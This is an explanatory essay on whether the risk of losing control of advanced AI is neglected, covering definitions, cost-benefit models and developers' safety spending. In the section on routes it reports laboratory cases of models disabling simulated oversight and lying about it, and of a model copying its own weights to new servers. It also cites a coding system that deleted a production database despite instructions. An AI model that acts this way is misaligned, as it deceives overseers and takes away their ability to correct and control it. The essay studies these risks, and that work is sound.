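# Is the risk of losing control of advanced AI neglected?

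## What loss of control means, and what it means to neglect it

Loss of control is a situation in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It remains hypothetical. Some researchers think it could end in human extinction, and others think it implausible. Critics accuse frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, of neglecting the problem, arguing that the pursuit of revenue and military advantage rewards speed and does little to reward caution. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how much the companies spend, and partly about definitions, since people mean several things by "loss of control" and at least three by "neglect".

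*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the worry about losing control of AI to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised it in the twentieth century.

### Definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) treats control as lost when nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system and getting it back under control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The report brings together the work of over 100 AI experts, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, an agenda that scientists, companies and officials drew up at meetings in Singapore, similarly defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside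 human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found an ambiguity in that last phrase, which also appeared in the 2025 edition of the international report. It leaves open whether a system counts as out of control if people could still regain control by accepting severe losses. Under the 2026 wording, such a system counts. Gruetzemacher bases a scheme for emergency planning on whether recovery is possible with severe losses or impossible. In the first case, governments need plans for cutting off data centres, networks or power. In the second, only work done beforehand can help.

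Looser definitions cover far more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). Read literally, that could cover a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that writers on the subject often don't explain what control is or what exactly people would lose.

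How neglected the risk looks depends on how loss of control is defined. If the term is defined loosely, losses of control happen all the time, and nearly everyone who makes AI more reliable is working on them. Under a strict definition, none has happened yet, and far fewer people count as working on the problem.

### Three routes

A system may undermine human control, people may hand control over, or influence may drift towards AI without anyone deciding that it should.

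Bengio and colleagues concentrate on systems that undermine control, which they call active loss of control, and they name three conditions for it. The system must be able to hide what it does, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it. It must tend to use these capabilities to undermine control. And people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing or permission to run code.

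Researchers have seen parts of this in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers after researchers presented them as its own. These settings were contrived, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that no system combined the capabilities well enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement is now ten months old and deserves less weight than when they made it, because by their own figures the length of task that AI agents could finish alone had been doubling about every seven months.

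Someone could order a system to behave like this, but the more common concern is that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Training can produce such a system because developers do not write a model's behaviour by hand. They choose a measure of success and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to raise its score, which reinforces any behaviour that scores well, intended or not. Sometimes the measure is a poor stand-in for the real aim, which researchers call goal misspecification. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. Sometimes the model learns a different goal from the one intended, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay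 in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The fear is that a more capable system with the same kind of error could foresee that its overseers would correct it, in which case concealing the error or resisting shutdown would help it achieve the goal it has. Early evidence also suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find behaviours that the training process rewards by mistake.

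People can also give up control to AI that isn't misaligned. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes, alongside active scenarios, passive ones in which people delegate important decisions to AI because competitors do so or because they trust its judgement. There is some evidence that people rely too much on AI. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. But both findings concern individuals, so they are only weak evidence that a government could become unable to overrule its AI systems.

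The third possibility is a gradual disempowerment that may take years, as society comes to depend on AI. Barrett and colleagues contrast this with a quick, overt takeover. Gruetzemacher writes that dependent people could lose survival skills or control of infrastructure, or become unable to agree among themselves to switch the systems off. Many writers treat this as a slow form of handing over control, and the border between the two is blurry. But a ministry that lets an AI system allocate its budget has made a decision that someone could identify and reverse, whereas in the gradual case nobody chooses the overall result, even though each step may be sensible.

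Different routes to losing control need different remedies. Tests for deception or sabotage apply to the active route but do little about dependence. Counting only these tests when measuring effort would therefore leave out the slower routes, which could be badly neglected even if the active one were not.

### From a deleted database to extinction

To find out what people have in mind when they describe a loss of control concretely, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were specific enough to estimate a cost. They rated each for severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used these ratings to derive three levels of loss of control.

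| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain, with economic damage below about $1.4 billion | A coding system wipes a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the systems offline |
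| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent damage | Humanity becomes extinct |

Of the three examples, only the database incident actually happened; the others are hypothetical. The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. All 12 of their scenarios met the threshold, with eight bounded and four ending in extinction. They conclude that a deviation should not count as loss of control.

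The chart behind the levels has axes for severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues lacked separate data and used one estimate of economic cost for both. A short disaster and a lasting nuisance of equal cost therefore land on the same spot. The scale is also logarithmic. A scenario's position is 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion), which puts the $1.4 billion line at 62 and the cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, at 71. An increase of ten points on either axis means roughly thirty times the cost. The chart works well enough for sorting a contained incident from a catastrophe, and Stix and colleagues say the boundaries are not exact.

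Small incidents may still matter as warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses warning levels from 0 to 5 to grade the evidence that control is slipping. Level 0 means no signs anywhere, level 1 means signs only in research settings, and level 2 means isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point the same way. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. A wiped database could count towards level 2, although it is not a loss of control on the Apollo scale. Stix and colleagues also see some contained deviations as warnings, and compare them to canaries in a coal mine. A developer's response to a minor incident is therefore evidence of how seriously it takes the larger risk.

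### Three senses of neglect

A field can be called neglected because it is small in total, because an extra dollar or worker would do more good there than on other problems, or because it is smaller than the risk warrants. People who argue about whether AI safety is neglected often switch between these meanings without saying so.

Total size is the easiest to measure. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scores problems by annual spending: 12 points for $100,000 or less, two points fewer for every tenfold increase, and 0 at $100 billion. It usually counts only direct effort, by people consciously working on the problem, although it notes that much progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other purposes. AI presents the same difficulty, because a team that improves a coding assistant by making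 it follow instructions more faithfully may also be making AI slightly easier to control.

The size of a field doesn't by itself show when the field is no longer neglected. In a 2023 forum discussion, *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* ("AIS" being AI safety), the commenter Jackson Wagner expected a field that was no longer neglected to look like the global campaigns against climate change, or the American military-industrial complex. That comparison depends on those efforts being the right size for their own problems, and on the loss of control of AI being a comparable problem.

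Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, usually mean the marginal sense. Holden Karnofsky developed a framework for it around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out the three factors with their units:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
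- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar (or extra person)

Multiply them and the middle units cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

Suppose a problem will kill 100,000 people, so solving 1% of it saves 1,000 lives. The world spends $10 million a year on it, and raising that by 1% solves a further 0.1% of the problem. Each extra dollar raises spending by 0.00001%, so it saves 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.001 lives, or one life for every $1,000. If the world instead spent $100 million, with importance and tractability unchanged, a 1% rise would cost $1 million and still save 100 lives, so saving a life would cost $10,000.

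That tenfold penalty for a crowded field is based on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* calls this the most plausible pattern for broad fields, but allows that returns may increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. If returns behave differently, low spending is a weaker guide to where money does most good. Anyone who can directly estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve doesn't need to measure neglectedness.

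The framework's results also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health. In AI, control-related safety research (the part aimed at loss of control) will always look more neglected than safety research as a whole, which also covers problems such as misuse and unreliable answers. As a partial remedy, 80,000 Hours suggests using the same definition to judge both a problem's scale and the effort already going into it.

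According to 80,000 Hours, low spending on a problem is a good sign for a would-be donor only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. Ageing research is small partly because many scientists think that ageing is very hard to prevent. A frontier developer might likewise spend little on loss of control because its staff have studied the risk and found it remote. Or it might spend little because most of the harm would fall on outsiders, which economists call an externality, while the company keeps the profit from moving fast. The budget could be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone which explanation is right.

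How much spending a risk warrants is a separate question from how it ranks against other problems, as the same numbers show. Suppose society will pay up to $20,000 to save a life. With logarithmic returns, the problem that threatens 100,000 people warrants $200 million, the level of spending at which saving another life costs $20,000. If its funding grew tenfold, from $10 million to $100 million, it would still have only half of what it warrants. But if another problem offered the chance to save a life for $5,000, a donor should fund that one first, even though both deserve more money.

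If the problem caused only 1,000 deaths, the result would reverse. Saving each life would cost a hundred times as much at any given level of spending, and the warranted budget would fall to $2 million. A field with $3 million a year would already be too large, even though that is very little by the standards of global problems and would score about 9 out of 12 on the 80,000 Hours spending scale.

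We therefore can't conclude much about whether the risk is neglected from the headcount or growth rate of work on loss of control alone. We also need to know how likely and how bad a loss of control would be, which experts disagree about widely, and how much of that risk an extra dollar of research would remove.

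## How much effort the risk would warrant

Economists' estimates of how much a society should spend on reducing the catastrophic risks of AI range from nothing to more than a fifth of national income. The estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions.

### Estimates of the probability

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Anyone setting a budget without knowing which respondents are right has a reason to look at the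 mean, because the average of their probabilities is the natural estimate.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. The survey's leader responds to such critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings lead people to underrate the method.

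The wording of a survey question affects the answers. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats did not dominate the answers, the team reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

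A newer panel forecast a more precise event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for May and June 2026. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

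Another group, of 272 experts, gave much higher numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they estimated that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. However, the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and its risks included false information and cyberattacks, which can happen without anyone losing control of AI.

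Individuals' estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though people on the list meant different things by "doom". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, put it at one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026). *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

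In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave one of the most specific forecasts. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the risk would be significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Takeover here means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control. In a Toronto lecture quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, Christiano said that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Such a takeover fits the definition of loss of control but need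 not mean extinction.

Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if developers do not slow down. If three in ten such cases ended in takeover, the chance of takeover would be 10%. A sceptic can therefore dispute either how soon superintelligence will arrive or how hard it will be to control. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the chance near 50% over three years if the companies take no proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would give only 27% over three years, so the longer forecast must assume that the danger grows, that the companies do less about it, or both.

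None of these figures comes from counting past cases. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a number like the "more than 10%" that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave for the next decade sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The same is true of LeCun's 0.01%. The answers also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median, and people who choose to work on AI safety are probably self-selected in a similar way. No single percentage deserves much trust, but a government still has to choose a budget, so it helps to know how small the risk, or the effect of spending, would have to be for the right budget to be zero.

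### The value of a lower risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at around $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death.

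At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person (1% × $10 million), which is more than the annual American GDP per person of about $85,000. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that barely lowers it is worth far less. The table applies Jones's figure to about 340 million Americans.

| Fall in the risk of death | Worth to each person | Worth to the United States |
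|---|---|---|
| From 1% to zero | $100,000 | $34 trillion |
| From 1% to 0.9% | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| From 1% to 0.99% | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| From 1% to 0.999% | $100 | $34 billion |

A programme that cost $50 billion and achieved only the last of these would be a waste of money, however terrible the danger.

Jones's full model has a person divide income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

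s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 years of average American consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so the person should spend nearly 2% of income.

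Because η changes as people do the easiest work first, Jones then assumes a curve for how spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, there is a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a total equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the optimal spending is 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs, including risks between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

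These shares look too high for Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person at today's income, while cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At the 5% median from the researcher survey, the best budget is roughly 8% of GDP a year. Jones's conclusion therefore holds at that median, but not at a 1% risk with the rest of the baseline unchanged.

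The rest of the baseline is very pessimistic about research, however, since the United States spends some $30 trillion to remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. Early spending might achieve far more per dollar, particularly in a small field. If returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier example of a problem that kills 100,000 people, the best budget is never zero. A break-even test avoids assuming how returns change with spending. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. If only American lives are counted, a year of that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 11,000. For a budget of $1 billion, the required reduction is 1 in 3.4 million.

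None of this depends on concern for people not yet born. In a chapter on catastrophe policy, Shulman and Thornley also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on catastrophic risks. But the risk Jones considers includes deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist's engineered virus, so only part of any such budget would go toward preventing loss of control.

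### Dividing up the chips

For a frontier developer, compute may be scarcer than money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers, so a chip used for one is unavailable for the other two.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Compute doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute, because better models help build their successors.

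The hazard in each month of this period is the chance that people permanently lose control that month, given that they haven't already. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard lasting a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is then 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11%. Some of the hazard comes from each month spent with a model of a given capability, and some from each step up in capability. Slowing down therefore adds months of exposure, but it also gives safety researchers more time. What they learn lowers the hazard at every later stage, so early work reduces the risk more than late work.

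Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 75%, based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that a stricter safety regime would lower this to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause gives the same reduction. Gan also runs the model from 25%, and says that the results show what these judgements imply and are not estimates of the real danger.

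Suppose a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the AI services they would have had during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the developer uses the freed compute to keep safety's share at a constant 14.8%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and cuts back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the probability falls to 51%, and no capability arrives late. If the probability starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. From either starting point, this approach cuts the cumulative hazard by a little under half.

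So an optimist and a pessimist should divide a given sacrifice in the same way, and they disagree only about how large it should be. Even if the probability of losing control starts at 5%, the policy lowers it to 2.6%. If losing control meant that everyone died, Jones's simple calculation would value that reduction at about $240,000 a person, which is a lot compared with two months of lost AI services. If customers gave up 69% of their services and the developer also slowed capability research, the probability could fall from 75% to 21%, with a delay of under three months.

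The reliability of this result depends mostly on the estimate of how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured this, so Gan fitted it to a forecaster's judgement. In the model, half of the learning would happen without any dedicated compute, and doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan also assumes that there is a single developer, that it obeys its regulator, and that the danger ends when the 18 months of progress do. If control becomes harder to keep after that, the model overstates the benefits.

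### Nuclear power and aviation

Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. It is hard to compare this share with safety spending in other dangerous industries, because their safety costs are hard to separate from their other costs. A reactor's containment building exists to keep radiation in, but no operator could run a plant without one, so its cost is both a safety cost and an ordinary cost of producing electricity. In a 2020 Joule paper, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of American containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise. In aviation, the second pilot and the spare hydraulic system raise the same difficulty.

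Regulators in these industries mostly set a standard and leave companies to pay whatever it costs to meet it, rather than prescribing a share of spending. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. A 10% chance of catastrophe far exceeds what that kind of standard would allow, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls that level of risk unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks. Many people in national security seem to agree. In a survey described in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

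Safety is harder to demonstrate for advanced AI than for aircraft. Aircraft engineers know most of the ways planes fail, and they can check their calculations against a long record of flights and accidents. No such record exists for loss of control, so a developer could spend a third of its budget on safety and still be unable to show that it had met any standard. The incentives differ too. A manufacturer whose planes crash loses its customers and may go bankrupt, so it bears some of the harm itself, whereas nearly all the victims of a loss of control would be people outside the company that developed the AI.

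### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this way of posing the problem is mistaken. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between what AI can do and what organisations use it for. After the first power stations opened, electric motors took nearly forty years to raise productivity much, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

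Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that capability is different from power. A company has little reason to put an AI system in charge of anything important until the system has done smaller jobs reliably, and those jobs would expose many of its faults. People can also keep it in check with monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. They regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of shock. If they are right, the risk is small and specialised research does little to reduce it. Under those conditions, the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero.

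Some recent evidence fits their view. Patel's interview addressed why revenue growth was slowing even though the evaluator METR had found that AI progress had doubled. Slow adoption would produce such a gap. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. *Will AI kill us all* points out that systems which propose and test changes to themselves are not enough to demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

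It is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would say AI surely can't do soon, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's reflections after a safety meeting that October. Christiano points to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this because their argument is about how quickly people put AI to use.

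A more serious problem for them is that AI's fastest adopters may be its developers. A developer that uses its models to speed up its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or ministries to reorganise. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. Smaller jobs also don't always reveal faults safely. The IST survey's lead author mentions recent cybersecurity incidents "involving loss of control of frontier models". Under the definitions used earlier, contained incidents of this kind would count as warnings rather than losses of control, but they show models exceeding their limits before anyone had given them power. The central disagreement is whether an AI system could gain power that nobody chose to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for doubting this are weaker in a developer's own data centre than in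 the wider economy.

### Present harms

Other critics accept that people might one day lose control of AI but think other problems should come first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that policymakers and researchers had limited resources and should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks. Shendruk thinks talk of extinction distracts people from what is really going on. The harms these critics have in mind are already happening. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the 2022 figure, and many of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists expect AI-enabled deception to drive further losses.

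The Brookings argument depended heavily on timing. In July 2025, Brookings argued that AI companies were not very close to building a threatening system, that larger training runs had stopped producing gains, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. Those claims look much less plausible now. Brookings also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. Those researchers may still be right, since developers have changed their methods as well as their scale. But Brookings said that protective measures would become necessary as general intelligence drew nearer, so by its own reasoning the problem should be a higher priority now than it was then.

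Critics can also argue that visible harms deserve more weight than imagined ones, regardless of when they would occur. Cost-benefit analysis already discounts uncertain harms by multiplying them by their probability. A 1% chance that all 340 million Americans die still comes to 3.4 million expected deaths. People who distrust the 1% estimate have good reason to lower it, and the expected deaths with it, but not to set it to zero.

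The claim that worrying about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms is easier to test. In experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. These results are about public opinion and may not apply to government budgets.

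Money for research on loss of control doesn't have to come from the budget for fighting fraud. In Gan's model, it comes from capability research or from customers. Some work helps with both problems, and Brookings expected research on the misaligned behaviour of today's models to yield clues about more capable ones. The time of experienced researchers and legislators is harder to share, and a parliament that spends a session on rules for superintelligence may well put off a law on deepfakes.

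## What developers and funders spend on safety

The developer in Gan's model gives safety research 5% of its compute when moving at full speed. Gan had to assume that share because frontier developers have published very little about how they divide their compute. Staff, publications and grants are easier for outsiders to observe, but they are less precise measures of the effort going into loss of control.

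### A week of Anthropic's compute

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released what appears to be the first measured figure of this kind from a frontier developer. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three things the company now tracks: how much of its AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Compute use can be audited in a way that researchers' attitudes to risk cannot, because chips draw power and leave logs.

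Between July 13 and July 20, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute. The company calls this estimate conservative, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the release by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The estimate leaves out work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are models that screen other models' inputs and outputs for danger. Share of compute is also a poor measure of effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, and theoretical work on oversight can take months while using almost none.

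Anthropic gave a second figure, 12%, and news reports disagree about what it means. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for R&D done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all R&D compute used for AI-driven work, whether or not that work concerned safety. The first reading would mean that safety's share of compute is twice as large when AI does the research, but on the second, the figure doesn't measure safety work. It shouldn't be quoted as a safety share until someone confirms which reading is correct.

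A week is also a short period to measure. Suppose safety teams use 60 of the 1,000 units of compute in R&D, and then a training run that took 500 units ends and the company moves those chips to serving customers. Safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6% to 12%, although the safety teams' work has not changed. Anthropic also did the counting itself. It said it would bring in independent evaluators, with access close to that of its own risk staff, to monitor figures like these. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had begun working with such evaluators by November.

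We can roughly convert the 6% to dollars. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that paying customers take up at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending. If all the rest went to R&D, safety research would get about 4% of the total. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four percent of that is around $400 million in three months, almost as much as the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in 2023.

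Spending on safety therefore looks small as a share but large in total. By the break-even test applied earlier to Jones's figures, a budget of $1.6 billion a year pays for itself if it reduces by about 1 in 2 million the chance that every American dies. But 4% is far below the 14.8% of compute that the regulator in Gan's model could secure for safety with a loss of about two months' worth of AI services. It is also a little below the 5% of all compute that safety gets at the start of Gan's model. Because capability research takes 50% there, safety's share of R&D compute is 9%, one and a half times what Anthropic measured.

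Anthropic published its methods partly so that other developers could adopt them. For now, companies have no common method, so Anthropic's figures for one week can't be compared with those of other companies. OpenAI's 20% figure, for instance, is the overhead of monitoring its models rather than a share of research.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It set up a Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems within those four years.

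Because OpenAI's pledge covered 20% of the compute it had secured "to date" in 2023, the pledged amount would become a smaller share of its compute as the company grew. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the pledged amount would be under 7% of the total after one year, about 2% after two and under 1% after three. Falling chip prices would make the share shrink faster. By mid-2026, OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while giving the team a smaller share of its compute than Anthropic was giving its safety researchers. This assumes that "secured" meant the chips OpenAI already had. If it included chips on order, the pledge covered more compute.

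OpenAI seems not to have given the team that much computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other groups.

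In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team, which it had formed in September 2024, and gave the six or seven members other jobs. This is weaker evidence of neglect than the Superalignment case, in which people inside the company said the team never received its stated budget. Despite the Mission Alignment team's name, OpenAI described its work as helping employees and the public understand the company's mission, which has little to do with controlling a model. Former members may also carry on the same work elsewhere in the company, so it is unclear how much research stopped.

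### Counting people

A September 2025 count put the number of full-time workers in AI safety at about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers for 2022. For the new count, the author used Google and an AI research tool to find 70 technical organisations and 45 others, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety.

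The count includes few people at frontier developers and is a poor guide to their safety work. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about one in seven of the total. All 40 at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which suggests that the list missed the company's other safety teams. The non-technical list has ten people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and none at Anthropic.

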